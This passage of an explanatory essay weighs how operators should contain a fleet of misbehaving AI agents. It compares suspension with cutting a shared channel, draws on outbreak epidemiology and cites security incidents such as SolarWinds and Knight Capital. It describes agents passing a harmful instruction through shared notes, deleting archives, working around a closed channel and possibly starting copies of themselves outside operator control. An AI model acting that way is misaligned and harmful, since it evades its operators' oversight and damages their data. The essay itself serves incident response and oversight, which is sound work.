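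If an operator knows the cause is contagion but has no channel to cut, suspending the fleet immediately costs $160,000, while waiting two hours and then suspending costs about $123,000. Waiting saves money at first because, until 80 agents are misbehaving, a suspension costs more per hour than the harm it prevents. But waiting is risky because it requires an accurate count of the misbehaving agents, which double in number every hour. An operator who doesn't suspend the fleet until the end of the fourth hour pays $216,000.

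Delay costs nothing if the harm is already complete, and a suspension then spends $160,000 to prevent nothing.

### When the fleet's work is critical

Even for ordinary work, suspension is only slightly cheaper than the alternatives. At $55 per agent-hour instead of $40, suspension would cost $220,000, more than doing nothing would cost whichever of the two causes was responsible.

Now suppose the agents dispatch ambulances, and suspension and the channel cut each do ten times as much damage as before. Suspension costs $1.6 million over four hours. The cut costs $240,000 under contagion and $400,000 under a common cause. Keeping everything running costs $216,000 under contagion and $200,000 under a common cause, as it did at the start, so it now costs the least in both cases.

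If the repair takes six hours, doing nothing costs $885,000 under contagion, compared with $360,000 for the cut. Under a common cause, doing nothing costs $300,000 and the cut costs $600,000. The cut therefore becomes the best choice when the probability of contagion is above about 0.36. Suspension, at $2.4 million, still costs far more than either alternative. In this fleet, it would be worth its cost only while more than 800 of the 1,000 agents were misbehaving. The operators would do better to buy standby capacity in advance, so that suspending the agents no longer stops the ambulances.

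### Harm that nobody can undo

One way to account for permanent damage is to assign it a higher dollar cost. If a misbehaving agent does $1,000 of harm an hour instead of $500, the probability of contagion above which cutting the channel is better than suspending everything rises from 0.375 to about 0.81. Above $1,750 an hour, suspension is better even if contagion is certain, because the 20 agents that carry on after a cut do too much damage.

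A higher price still leaves out part of the problem. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions with uncertain environmental costs, such as whether to develop wild land. They found that in some important cases the uncertainty itself reduces the net benefit of development, which favours some restriction. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain why. Land left wild this year can still be developed next year, when people know more, but developed land can't be made wild again. Someone who replaces the unknown future with its average value and decides once and for all ignores the value of being able to decide later.

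The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that may contain something precious. Preserving the forest is worth 320 if it does and only 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it in the second period is worth 140 either way. Someone who waits to find out can choose the more valuable option in either case.

A suspended fleet is a little like the uncleared forest, because the operators can switch it back on. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent is about to delete an archive, nobody can tell which one, and there is a 30% chance that the company has no other copy and would lose $400,000. Ignoring all other harm, letting the fleet run has an expected cost of $120,000 (0.3 × $400,000), while suspending it for the full four hours costs $160,000. An operator who considers only these two choices will let it run.

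But a short suspension can be right even when a long one is not. Checking for a second copy takes one hour, so the operators can suspend the fleet for that hour at $40,000, restart it if they find a copy, and keep it down for the other three hours only if they don't. The expected cost is $40,000 + 0.3 × $120,000 = $76,000, which is $44,000 less than the better of the two fixed choices.

The argument holds only if the operators learn something during the suspension. If the hour-long check could not settle whether a copy existed, the choice would again be between $120,000 and $160,000, and the operators should let the fleet run. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* states the general condition that delay is better only if the decision will be better informed later or the action itself will have become more beneficial. A suspension during which nobody investigates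 does not meet this condition.

The choice depends on how much of the harm from each option operators could repair or compensate for afterwards, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle it. Arrow and Fisher held that an irreversible act may still be worth doing, with the lost flexibility counted as one disadvantage among others. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way. An hour of lost work can't be recovered, and neither can an hour in which the ambulance agents were off.

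Fisher and Hanemann also discuss a case in which the argument reverses. If people can learn the consequences of development only by developing, the case for some development is stronger. Their example is oil off the Californian coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. A fleet may be similar if operators can identify the cause only by watching agents at work. Fisher and Hanemann then ask how much development is needed to get the information, and for a fleet, very little may be enough. If the operators suspend 990 agents and leave ten running under observation, and this keeps the test to one hour, the expected cost is at most about $127,100, even if all ten misbehave. Suspending every agent and testing for two hours costs $135,000.

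### Objections to the sum

The probabilities are guesses, because nobody has the incident statistics to say whether the chance of contagion is 0.3 or 0.5, and the $500 figure is not much more reliable. However, the operator needs to know only which side of the threshold the true figure lies on, and mistakes near the threshold cost little. An operator who puts the chance of contagion at 0.5 when a better-informed colleague would say 0.25 cuts the channel at an expected cost of $180,000 instead of suspending for $160,000, an expected loss of $20,000. A confident error costs more, since cutting the channel when the cause is certainly a common one wastes $60,000.

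An operator who refuses to assign any probabilities still has to choose, and different decision rules favour different options. One rule is to pick the option with the smallest worst-case cost, which is suspension, because it never costs more than $160,000 while the cut can cost $220,000. Another is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning how much more an option could cost than the best choice. This rule favours the cut, which can cost at most $60,000 more than the best choice, while suspension can cost $100,000 more. An operator who leaves out the probabilities therefore still makes the judgement implicitly, by choosing a rule.

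A more serious problem is that the two causes can occur together, as they probably did in the attack on Hugging Face. If 100 agents start with the bad instruction and also infect others, doing nothing for four hours costs about $988,000. Cutting the channel still costs $220,000 and suspension $160,000, the same as for a common cause alone. Evidence that agents are copying each other therefore does not by itself justify cutting only the channel, because the probability to compare with 0.375 is that of contagion *without* a common cause.

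A small chance of an extreme loss can determine which option is cheaper. Suppose agents left running after a cut have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 million loss. That adds $100,000 to the cut's expected cost, making suspension much cheaper at even odds. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it adds $10,000 and the cut is cheaper. The expected costs are equal at 1 in 5,000, but no one can tell these probabilities apart for a kind of incident that has hardly ever happened.

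*Ruin is forever*, Resilience's commentary on a paper that Nassim Nicholas Taleb co-wrote about genetically modified crops and nuclear power, reports the view that the precautionary principle applies when the risk of ruin is systemic. That is narrower than the conclusion some people draw, that operators should stop calculating once ruin is possible. The philosopher Peterson argued that the principle cannot tell anyone which option to choose, because it conflicts with well-established requirements on rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* replies that some of his premises are wrong.

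For a fleet, the narrow view seems more usable. Almost any agent could conceivably cause a catastrophe, and so could the sudden loss of an agent that a hospital relies on. If every conceivable catastrophe had to be prevented, the ambulance fleet would have to be both suspended and kept running. It is more sensible to list in advance the few systems where a single bad action could be ruinous, and to suspend agents with access to them without first weighing the expected harms. The list will be incomplete, but people can debate it before an incident.

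The last objection is that the example assumes a real incident, whereas operators start from an alert that may be false. Suppose a one-hour test also exposes false alarms. Suspending the fleet during the test saves about $85,700 per real incident compared with doing nothing for four hours, and each false alarm costs $40,000, so suspension saves money overall if there are at most two false alarms per real incident. Cutting the channel during the test saves about $90,700 per real incident and costs $5,000 per false alarm, so it saves money with up to about 18. Staff who have sat through several needless shutdowns may also be slower to order the next one, an effect these figures don't include. If false alarms are frequent, operators should therefore cut the channel first, even when they lean towards a common cause, and can wait for the test result before deciding whether to suspend the fleet.

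## What does outbreak response show about acting early?

The figures in the cost example are invented, and nobody has seen enough misbehaving agent fleets to replace them with real ones. Health officials have a much longer record of acting on outbreaks of unknown origin, and they start with a similar problem. When many people fall ill within a few days, they may have infected one another or all eaten the same contaminated food.

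### Telling a bad meal from a spreading disease

In a *common-source outbreak*, people fall ill from exposure to the same source, such as a contaminated dish at a wedding. This corresponds to a common cause in an agent fleet. In a *propagated outbreak*, the illness passes from person to person, which corresponds to contagion between agents.

Epidemiologists start by plotting when each patient fell ill. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, a single contaminated meal causes a rapid rise in cases and then a gradual fall, with most cases inside one incubation period (the time between exposure and symptoms). If exposure continues for weeks, as it did with a contaminated salami in 2009 and 2010, cases rise more slowly and may level off. A disease that spreads from person to person tends to cause waves of cases about one incubation period apart, each larger than the last until something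 curbs the growth.

Investigators also look at who falls ill next. In August 1976, officials learned of deaths from what looked like influenza among older men who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that by the next day investigators had evidence against influenza, because nobody else in the patients' households had caught the illness. Laboratory tests ruled out influenza a day later. The illness was new and is now called Legionnaires' disease.

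The two kinds of outbreak need different remedies. CDC's *Principles of Epidemiology*, a training manual, explains that investigators of plague or botulism look for the source to eradicate it, whereas investigators of measles, tuberculosis or syphilis look for patients' contacts to interrupt transmission. When a cluster of botulism cases in Taiwan pointed to one manufacturer's canned peanuts, officials recalled the peanuts nationwide. Isolating the patients would have protected nobody, because botulism does not spread between people and the peanuts would still have been in kitchens. In a measles outbreak, every patient is a new source of infection, so officials cannot stop it by recalling a product.

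Officials can remove the source of an outbreak before they fully understand it. In 1989, US investigators linked a severe muscle and blood disorder to the food supplement L-tryptophan. The supplement came off the market at once, although investigators took much longer to identify the contaminant in it.

They do need a rough idea of the source and how the disease spreads, however. When either is unknown, the CDC manual gives investigation a higher priority than control. Google advises its engineers to do the opposite and contain the damage first. The advice probably differs because an operator can suspend the whole fleet, while an epidemiologist who doesn't know how a disease spreads has no single measure that will stop it.

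### When isolating the sick is enough

*R0*, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of people one patient infects when everyone else is susceptible. If R0 is 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight. An outbreak grows only while each case produces more than one new case on average, so control measures work by bringing that average below 1.

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when it is enough to isolate people who show symptoms. They define *θ* (theta) as the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear, or that comes from people who never develop any. If isolation is perfect and begins as soon as symptoms do, a patient can infect others only during that hidden period. This leaves R0 × θ new cases per patient, and the outbreak dies out if

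θ < 1 ÷ R0.

When R0 is 2, the limit on θ is 0.5. If θ is 0.3, each patient infects 0.6 people on average before isolation and the outbreak shrinks, but if θ is 0.6, that average rises to 1.2 and the outbreak grows. Starting from 100 cases, and ignoring that an outbreak eventually runs out of people to infect, the number of new cases in each round of infection would be as follows:

| Round | No isolation | Isolation, θ = 0.3 | Isolation, θ = 0.6 |
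| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 200 | 60 | 120 |
| Second | 400 | 36 | 144 |
| Third | 800 | 22 | 173 |
| Tenth | 102,400 | Fewer than 1 | 619 |

When θ is 0.6, isolation cuts the tenth round from over 100,000 cases to about 600. But officials who rely on it alone will still have more patients every week and will eventually need a broader measure.

In practice, isolation is imperfect and delayed. If it removes only a fraction *ε* of the transmission that would follow symptoms, each patient infects R0 × (1 − ε + εθ) people. With R0 at 2 and θ at 0.3, isolation has to remove more than 71% of that transmission to bring the number below one. Delay has the same effect as a higher θ, because a patient who waits two days for a hospital bed keeps infecting people. A slow enough response can therefore have the same effect as raising θ from 0.3 to 0.6.

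Fraser and colleagues estimated both numbers for four diseases.

| Disease | R0 | Limit for θ | Estimated θ | Their prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARS (Hong Kong) | 2 to 4 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Below 0.11 | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.2 | Needs contact tracing as well |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | As low as 0.05 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Very hard to control even with both |
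| HIV | Up to about 5 | As low as 0.2 | Above 0.8 | Neither would have done much early on |

The SARS virus spread faster than HIV in some settings but was much easier to stop, because its carriers were visibly ill before they became very infectious. A related virus causes COVID-19, but *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* assumed that 48% of its transmission occurred before symptoms appeared.

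### The hidden period in an agent

An agent's first action that sets off an alarm is the equivalent of a symptom. Suppose an agent reads advice in the shared notes to delete old archives. At ten o'clock it copies the advice into a summary for other agents, and at eleven it deletes its first file. Every agent that picks up the advice from that summary before eleven counts towards θ. If each carrier passes the advice to two others that go on to delete files, and 60% of this spread happens before the carrier's own first deletion, stopping each agent at its first deletion won't end the contagion. The operators also have to reach agents that have taken in the advice but not yet acted on it, which may mean stopping every agent that opened the notes, or the whole fleet.

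An agent that reads the advice but does not pass it on to other agents does not raise θ. It will probably delete files later, but it causes no new cases before then, so stopping it at its first deletion is soon enough to prevent further spread.

Stopping an agent is also a weaker measure than isolating a patient if other agents can still read its notes. In the formula, ε is then close to zero, and each carrier still produces nearly two more.

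If a common cause accounts for all the misbehavior, no agent affects another and R0 is zero. Meeting the condition θ < 1 ÷ R0 is then no reassurance, because the condition covers only cases caused by other cases, and the faulty batch of tasks keeps producing new cases.

Fraser and colleagues point out that officials can estimate θ early by tracing contacts and counting how many patients caught the disease from someone without symptoms. A provenance record would allow the same count in a fleet. But the estimate can go out of date. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* found that as hospitals isolated patients faster, people with few symptoms probably caused a growing share of the remaining infections. As operators get better at stopping flagged agents, unflagged agents should likewise cause a growing share of the remaining spread. No AI company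 appears to have published an estimate of R0 or θ for a fleet.

### The American cities of 1918

People can spread influenza before they have symptoms, so isolating only the sick works poorly against it. In the autumn of 1918, many US cities also closed schools, churches and theatres and banned public gatherings, which restricted mostly healthy people. Some did so within days of their first cases and others much later.

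*Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch, 2007) compares the timing of 19 kinds of measure in 17 cities with the cities' death rates. Cities that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about 50% lower than cities that did not. Their total excess deaths (deaths above the normal level) were only about 20% lower, and the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker. Individual cities could differ more. National Geographic's *How some cities ‘flattened the curve’ during the 1918 flu pandemic* gives about 358 deaths per 100,000 people over six months in St. Louis, which quickly banned most public gatherings, and 748 in Philadelphia. However, two cities picked for their contrast are much weaker evidence than all 17.

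Correia, Luck and Verner (2022), in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, repeated the comparison with 46 cities. They too found that peak mortality from influenza and pneumonia was about 50% lower in cities that acted quickly and strictly. They estimated that total excess deaths were 24 to 34% lower in those cities, but note that some other researchers found smaller or less reliable reductions.

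The reduction in total deaths may be smaller because cities lifted their measures while many people could still catch the disease. Scientific American describes second peaks in deaths in several cities that apparently reopened too soon. Neil Ferguson, who worked with Fraser on the 2004 paper, told the magazine that these cities were largely "delaying the inevitable", although the measures could prevent the extra deaths that come with very rapid spread.

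None of these comparisons is an experiment, since nobody assigned closures to cities at random. The epidemic moved from east to west, so western cities had more warning and tended to act faster. Their residents also had more time to start avoiding each other without an order. The virus may have weakened on the way, which would have made cities hit later look successful whatever they did, although Correia and colleagues cite the historian Alfred Crosby's view that it weakened too slowly for a few weeks to matter much. They still found lower mortality after adjusting for longitude, the date the flu arrived, population density, poverty and air pollution, but these adjustments cannot rule out the effect of differences that nobody measured.

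Some of the historical record is also less encouraging. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures* reports that Lomé, in British-occupied Togo, isolated patients and their contacts, halted traffic and closed its schools and churches, yet influenza was well established there by October. Edmonton, in Canada, closed its public places without any obvious effect on the epidemic. The dates and descriptions of the measures may also be unreliable. The historian Barry (2007) raised concerns in *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* about the accuracy of later accounts of what New York and Chicago did.

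The evidence still favours early action, but an operator may know less than officials did in 1918. Those officials did not know what caused the disease, but they knew that it spread where people crowded together, as Correia and colleagues show from newspapers of the time. An operator with 20 misbehaving agents may not even know whether anything is spreading. That knowledge mattered because the American closures would have done little against a contaminated food that people ate at home.

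The closures also seem to have added little economic harm. Correia and colleagues found that business suffered about as much in lenient cities as in strict ones, because workers fell ill and customers stayed away regardless. In a fleet of AI agents, by contrast, healthy agents keep working at full speed while others misbehave, so nearly all the work lost during a suspension is work they would otherwise have done.

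### Spanish cucumbers, 2011

In May 2011, people in northern Germany began to fall ill from O104:H4, a dangerous strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. *Epidemiologie des EHEC O104:H4/HUS-Ausbruchs in Deutschland, Mai bis Juli 2011* reports more than 3,800 patients and 53 deaths. The outbreak had a common source, so officials had to find the contaminated food and remove it, but they first blamed the wrong food.

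Food Safety News' *Profile of Germany's Catastrophic Sproutbreak* traces the error to laboratory tests that found harmful *E. coli* on four cucumbers, three of them from Spain. It took days to establish that the Spanish cucumbers did not carry the outbreak strain. The likely source was fenugreek sprouts. Restaurants had often mixed the sprouts into salads with cucumbers, tomatoes and lettuce, and few patients mentioned eating sprouts.

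Wrongly blaming Spanish cucumbers for the outbreak cost growers money. Just Food's *Germany E. coli outbreak is over say officials* reports lower sales of fresh produce in several European markets. Avoiding the cucumbers also did nothing to protect anyone from the contaminated sprouts. Giving up all restaurant salads would have avoided both, but with even larger losses for growers of lettuce and tomatoes. Unlike a narrow measure, a broad one can still protect people when officials know roughly where the danger lies but blame the wrong item.

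Speed mattered too. New illnesses peaked on May 22, but the evidence for sprouts became firm only around June 10, so most patients had eaten the contaminated food before anyone could have warned them about it. In *EHEC Outbreak 2011*, Germany's risk assessment agency, BfR, regards fenugreek seed from Egypt as the cause. Nobody produced microbiological evidence for this, so officials who insisted on finding the strain on the seed before acting would still have been waiting after the outbreak ended.

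### The vaccine for a pandemic that never came

In February 1976, laboratories identified a flu virus similar to the 1918 virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Blood tests indicated that it had spread from person to person there and infected more than 200 recruits. Officials searched the surrounding communities and found no further cases. The government set out to vaccinate the entire US population. Krause (2006) notes in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that the memory of 1918 strongly influenced this decision.

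Sencer and Millar give a practical reason for the hurry. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished that year's supply. If they slaughtered the roosters as usual, they could not start again for several months. This was a reason to make the vaccine immediately, but not to start vaccinating, and one member of the government's advisory committee proposed storing it until it was needed. Other officials feared that once the virus appeared elsewhere, it would spread faster than anyone could vaccinate.

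The programme cost $137 million and vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. The virus did not spread. By December, doctors had found what looked like more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Because there was no sign of a pandemic to justify even a small risk, officials halted the programme on December 16.

Sencer and Millar, who describe themselves as insiders, defend erring on the side of overreaction when lives are at stake, but they concede that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate. Storing the vaccine would have used the early warning without exposing 45 million people to an irreversible risk. However, vaccination would have started later if the virus had returned, and in March 1976 nobody could say how much harm that delay would do. An operator can similarly prepare before deciding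 to act, for instance by copying the agents' memory at the first alarm and deciding later whether to erase it.

### Killing the neighbours' animals, 2001

Foot-and-mouth is a highly contagious disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. During the British epidemic of 2001, the government had animals killed on infected farms and on neighbouring farms where no animals had shown signs of disease.

The modellers who supported this policy made an argument similar to that of Fraser and colleagues. Animals could pass on the virus before a farmer noticed anything wrong, and reporting and slaughter took time, so the epidemic could keep growing if only visibly infected herds were killed. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* says that controls aimed at observed cases use resources efficiently but are often too weak, while controls aimed at a whole population, such as preventive culling,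 will most likely contain an epidemic but at a high cost. It also says that tracing and quarantine succeeded against smallpox and SARS but not in the British epidemic.

Veterinary critics replied that a shared boundary is a poor measure of exposure, since a neighbour's herd may never have come near the infected animals. They argued that faster slaughter on infected farms, along with inspections and tracing of dangerous contacts, could have controlled the disease while killing far fewer animals. They also said that the epidemic was already slowing before the wider cull could have had much effect, and that the models relied on weak data about how the virus moved between farms.

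The cull itself makes this dispute hard to settle, because a slaughtered herd that tested negative might or might not have caught the disease later if it had been left alive. The modellers can therefore count such a herd as a success, while the critics can count it as a waste.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The arithmetic of hidden transmission is the same for a virus and for a sentence in an agent's notes folder, because it depends only on who passes something on, how often and when. Other parts of the comparison do not hold, and some of the differences help the operators.

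A brief precautionary stop is easier to justify for a fleet of agents than for a farm, because operators can restart a paused agent, whereas nobody could revive the slaughtered British cattle. Operators can also copy an agent and run one copy with the shared notes and another without them. This controlled experiment, which was impossible in the cities of 1918, lets them learn what a suspended agent would have done.

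Identical instances make the danger greater. People differ in their resistance, and those who recover from influenza are usually protected for a while. Ferguson told Scientific American that a flu epidemic has to sicken about half of a population before enough people are resistant to stop it. A fleet may have no such limit. If one instance reads a note and deletes archives because of it, many others probably will too, and acting on the note doesn't make an agent immune. Differences in tasks provide some protection, as does chance, since identical agents don't always act alike. Similarity also makes repair easier, because operators can send a corrected instruction to every instance within minutes, while the 1976 vaccination campaign needed ten weeks to reach 45 million people.

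In a fleet, the curve of cases can also mislead anyone who reads it as an epidemiologist would. R0 is an average, and Fraser and colleagues' model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. But a note that one agent leaves in a popular folder might reach 200 others almost at once. Alarms would then rise suddenly and fall away, just as they would after a faulty batch of tasks, even though the problem had spread from one agent to others.

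The largest difference between a disease outbreak and a misbehaving fleet may be speed. Fraser and colleagues estimate the doubling time of cases early in an outbreak as approximately 0.69 × *Tg* ÷ (R0 − 1), where Tg is the average time between one infection and the infections it causes. With R0 at 2 and a Tg of three days, which is realistic for influenza, cases double about every two days. If agents passed on an instruction every three minutes instead, cases would double about every two minutes, and 20 affected agents would become 1,000 in about 12 minutes, which is faster than any investigator could trace contacts.

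Misbehavior could spread through a fleet in minutes, but that pattern has not been observed so far. The attack on Hugging Face took hours to draw in most of the agents on OpenAI's message board, so responders would have had time to interrupt it if they had been watching.

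## What does security incident handling say about containing before diagnosing?

Like epidemiologists, computer security staff must often act before they understand what is happening, but they work at a speed closer to an agent fleet's. An intruder who notices their response can change plans, which gives security staff a reason to wait that health officials lack.

### NIST's criteria

The second revision of the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in 2012 by the US standards institute NIST, says most incidents need early containment, partly because it gives staff time to work out a proper repair. The options include shutting a system down, disconnecting it from the network and disabling some of its functions. NIST lists six criteria for choosing among them. The right-hand column applies these criteria to the agents that were deleting files.

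| NIST's criterion | Question for the agent fleet |
| --- | --- |
| Potential damage and theft | How many files could the agents still delete, and do backups exist? |
| Need to preserve evidence | Would the measure erase the record of what the agents had read? |
| Service availability | What work would the healthy agents stop doing? |
| Time and resources needed | Can the engineer on duty do it alone, and how quickly? |
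| Effectiveness, partial or full | Could any agent go on deleting files afterwards? |
| Duration | Does the measure have to last four hours, two weeks or for good? |

The earlier example assigned values to damage, lost work, effectiveness and duration, but it assumed that every measure took effect at once and destroyed no evidence. NIST's list includes implementation time and the need to preserve evidence. However, it doesn't weight its criteria, so two competent teams could apply it to the same incident and reach opposite decisions.

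NIST also recommends writing a separate strategy in advance for each major type of incident, since malware that arrives by email needs different treatment from a flood of hostile traffic. An operator who can't tell whether misbehavior is spreading between agents or has a common cause doesn't know which type of incident they are facing. A company could avoid this problem by defining incident types by their visible harm, such as "agents are deleting files" or "agents have reached the internet", and writing a plan for each.

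NIST still asks staff for a quick initial analysis of which systems are affected, what started the incident and how it is happening, and says that full containment depends on determining the cause accurately. But it warns against spending much time identifying the attacking machine, which can be slow and futile. Responders therefore need a rough idea of where the harm is and how it works, but can find out later who is behind it.

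The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), is a complete rewrite that drops much of the practical detail because techniques now change too quickly for a fixed document. Its advice on containment drops the list of six but keeps duration as a factor. It adds the type of incident and risk factors such as how critical the system is, how far the attack has progressed and whether the organisation can recover. It also suggests letting software carry out some containment automatically, for instance by halting an infected program, while staff can still act by hand.

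### The case for watching first

Revision 3 tells responders to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with its counterparts in four other countries, advises responders to collect logs and other evidence first, and then to choose measures that won't alert the intruder.

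Suppose an intruder has stolen five passwords and the defenders know about two. If the defenders reset those two, the intruder can switch to the other three or create new accounts. The defenders also lose the two accounts through which they could watch the intruder. Blocking an internet address the intruder uses has the same drawback, because a new address is easy to get. An intruder who realises they have been detected may also hide their tracks, or do more damage while they still can. If the defenders had watched for another week, they might have found all five passwords and reset them on the same night.

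Nelson and colleagues also warn that a superficial search for other affected machines can lead staff to underestimate an incident, which may then continue indefinitely on the machines they missed.

Containment can also trigger harm directly. In an example from NIST, a malicious program on an infected machine regularly contacts another machine. When staff disconnect the infected machine, the contact fails, and the program responds by overwriting or encrypting the whole disk.

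Even so, NIST's 2012 guide calls delayed containment dangerous because the intruder may gain further access or break into other systems. It accepts watching the intruder only in a sandbox, an isolated environment to which staff redirect the intruder, and only after staff consult the organisation's lawyers. An organisation that knowingly leaves a compromised system running may be liable if the intruder uses it to attack somebody else. The matching passage in Revision 3 keeps the warning and the advice to consult lawyers but drops the sentence about liability, which doesn't change anyone's legal position.

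### Do these arguments apply to agents?

The case for watching an intruder before acting is that a defender can't remove them completely without knowing where they are. Fleet operators don't usually have this problem, because they can stop every agent at once without knowing which ones are involved. Stopped agents can't notice that they've been found out or change their plans. The fear of alerting the opponent is therefore an argument against containing a fleet piece by piece, but hardly against suspending all of it.

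Agents may also get around a block without realising that anyone is trying to stop them. A persistent agent can treat a closed channel as just another obstacle to its task, as the new message board that appeared after OpenAI's July repairs suggests.

The argument for learning the full extent is stronger when agents have left things outside the fleet that survive a suspension, such as unauthorised accounts, stolen logins and programs on other machines. If agents had started copies of themselves on machines the operator doesn't control, the operator would be in much the same position as the defender with two of the five passwords. In most other cases, the operator can stop the originals and watch copies in a sandbox, which is impossible with a human intruder.

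The warning about delay applies to AI agents almost unchanged, and the point about liability may be even stronger. NIST had in mind a victim whose computer had been taken over by a stranger. An agent is the operator's own software, using access the operator gave it, so an operator who watched it attack another company would find it harder to claim to be a victim. It is uncertain how a court would see this.

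### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline delivers nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. On May 7, 2021, it learned that criminals had broken into its office network and installed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the record of a Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs hearing on the attack, the company quickly disconnected the systems that operate the pipeline so that the attackers could not reach them from the office network. Disconnecting these systems made the pipeline unusable.

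The staff did not know how far the intruders had got. A month later, the company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators the investigation was still going on. Waiting for its findings would have given the attackers weeks to try to reach the pipeline's controls.

But the shutdown also led drivers to buy fuel in a panic, many petrol stations ran out, and prices rose sharply. Colonial also supplies airports and ambulances, so this was the kind of harmful stop that the ambulance fleet in the cost example was meant to illustrate. Blount paid the criminals about $4.4 million in bitcoin, saying that he had put the country's interests first and wanted the pipeline running again. The authorities later recovered most of the bitcoin. The operator of a suspended fleet would probably have no ransom to pay, but could face similar pressure to restart before it was safe.

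*Colonial Pipeline CEO Testifies Multiple Times Before Congress After Shutdown* quotes Blount as calling the shutdown "absolutely the right decision". He was defending his own company, but Senator Portman, who questioned him critically about its security, also thought disconnecting the systems was appropriate. Still, the staff closed the route before anyone saw whether the attackers would use it, so nobody can show that the shutdown was needed, just as nobody can show that killing the healthy herds in 2001 was.

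### SolarWinds, 2020

Many US government agencies monitored their networks with Orion, a program made by SolarWinds. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, secretly added malicious code to Orion while SolarWinds was building it. Customers who installed an affected version also installed the malicious code. The equivalent in an agent fleet would be a bad update, and therefore a common cause of misbehavior across agents.

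On December 13, 2020, CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* ordered civilian federal agencies to immediately disconnect or power down a range of versions of SolarWinds' Orion software. CISA knew that intruders were exploiting the software but did not yet know which versions contained the malicious code. SolarWinds was still working on a patch, and CISA called disconnection the only known remedy.

To preserve evidence, the directive made an exception for agencies with the right staff and tools, which had to copy the memory or operating systems of affected machines before disconnecting them. Other agencies had to disconnect at once. CISA also said that a disconnected machine should stay switched on if the agency could copy its contents or was looking for someone who could. This let the agency protect other machines straight away without losing what was in the affected machine's memory.

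CISA published an order that was bound to alert the intruders, three months after advising responders not to alert them. The earlier advice fit a different situation. The order applied to many agencies at once, and CISA judged the risk of leaving Orion connected unacceptable.

Five days later, CISA named the five versions that contained the malicious code. Other versions in the original range were clean, so any agency that had disconnected one of those lost a working tool for no benefit. The loss was awkward because agencies used Orion to monitor their networks, which helps when looking for intruders.

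The order was also too narrow. CISA found that the same intruders had entered some networks by routes unrelated to Orion, and disconnecting Orion did not close those routes. Detailed guidance on evicting the intruders was public by May 14, 2021, five months after the order, according to CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021). If agencies had waited for a complete plan before acting, the intruders could have used Orion throughout the winter.

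### Knight Capital, 2012

At Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, one of the firm's own programs went wrong, with no intruder involved. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US financial markets regulator, the SEC, describes how it happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The program, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In July 2012, Knight meant to install new code for it on eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. So when orders with that setting arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg.

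Power Peg originally stopped sending orders when a customer's request was complete. But in 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and did not retest the function, so it no longer stopped. In about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of orders to the exchanges while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight traded 397 million shares. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

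Senior staff saw a large position building when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where it came from. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved, and left it connected to the markets while engineers looked for the fault. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

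The engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, presumably because the most recent change is usually the first thing to suspect. That left the old code on those servers too, so new orders set off Power Peg there. The SEC found that this made the problem worse, but it gives only one figure for the whole loss, so it is unclear how much the attempted fix added to it.

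Undoing the latest change is often sensible, but here it relied on the mistaken diagnosis that the new code was faulty. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whichever code was to blame. It would not have undone the trades Knight had already made, and it would have delayed customers' legitimate orders, but that delay would have done less harm than losing $10 million a minute.

The same mistake could happen in an agent fleet. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents are deleting files because they missed an update that corrected a faulty instruction. If an operator blames the update and withdraws it from the other 980, all 1,000 agents will have the faulty instruction.

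### What Microsoft thinks is different about AI

Microsoft thinks most of the basics of incident response still apply to AI systems, including containment before investigation, but that the traditional way of finding and proving a cause does not. It adds that one person should clearly be in command, who need not be the best technical expert, and that responders should be open about what they know and what they only suspect.

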